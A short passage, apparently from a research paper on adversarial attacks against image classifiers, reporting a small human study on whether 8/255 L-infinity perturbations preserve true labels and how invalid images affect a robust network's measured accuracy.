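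An L-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the true label, at least when the attack targets a robust network. The study was small, and its participants knew the subject well. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%, so these images account for about 28% of its errors. People could still recognise the right object in most of the other images.
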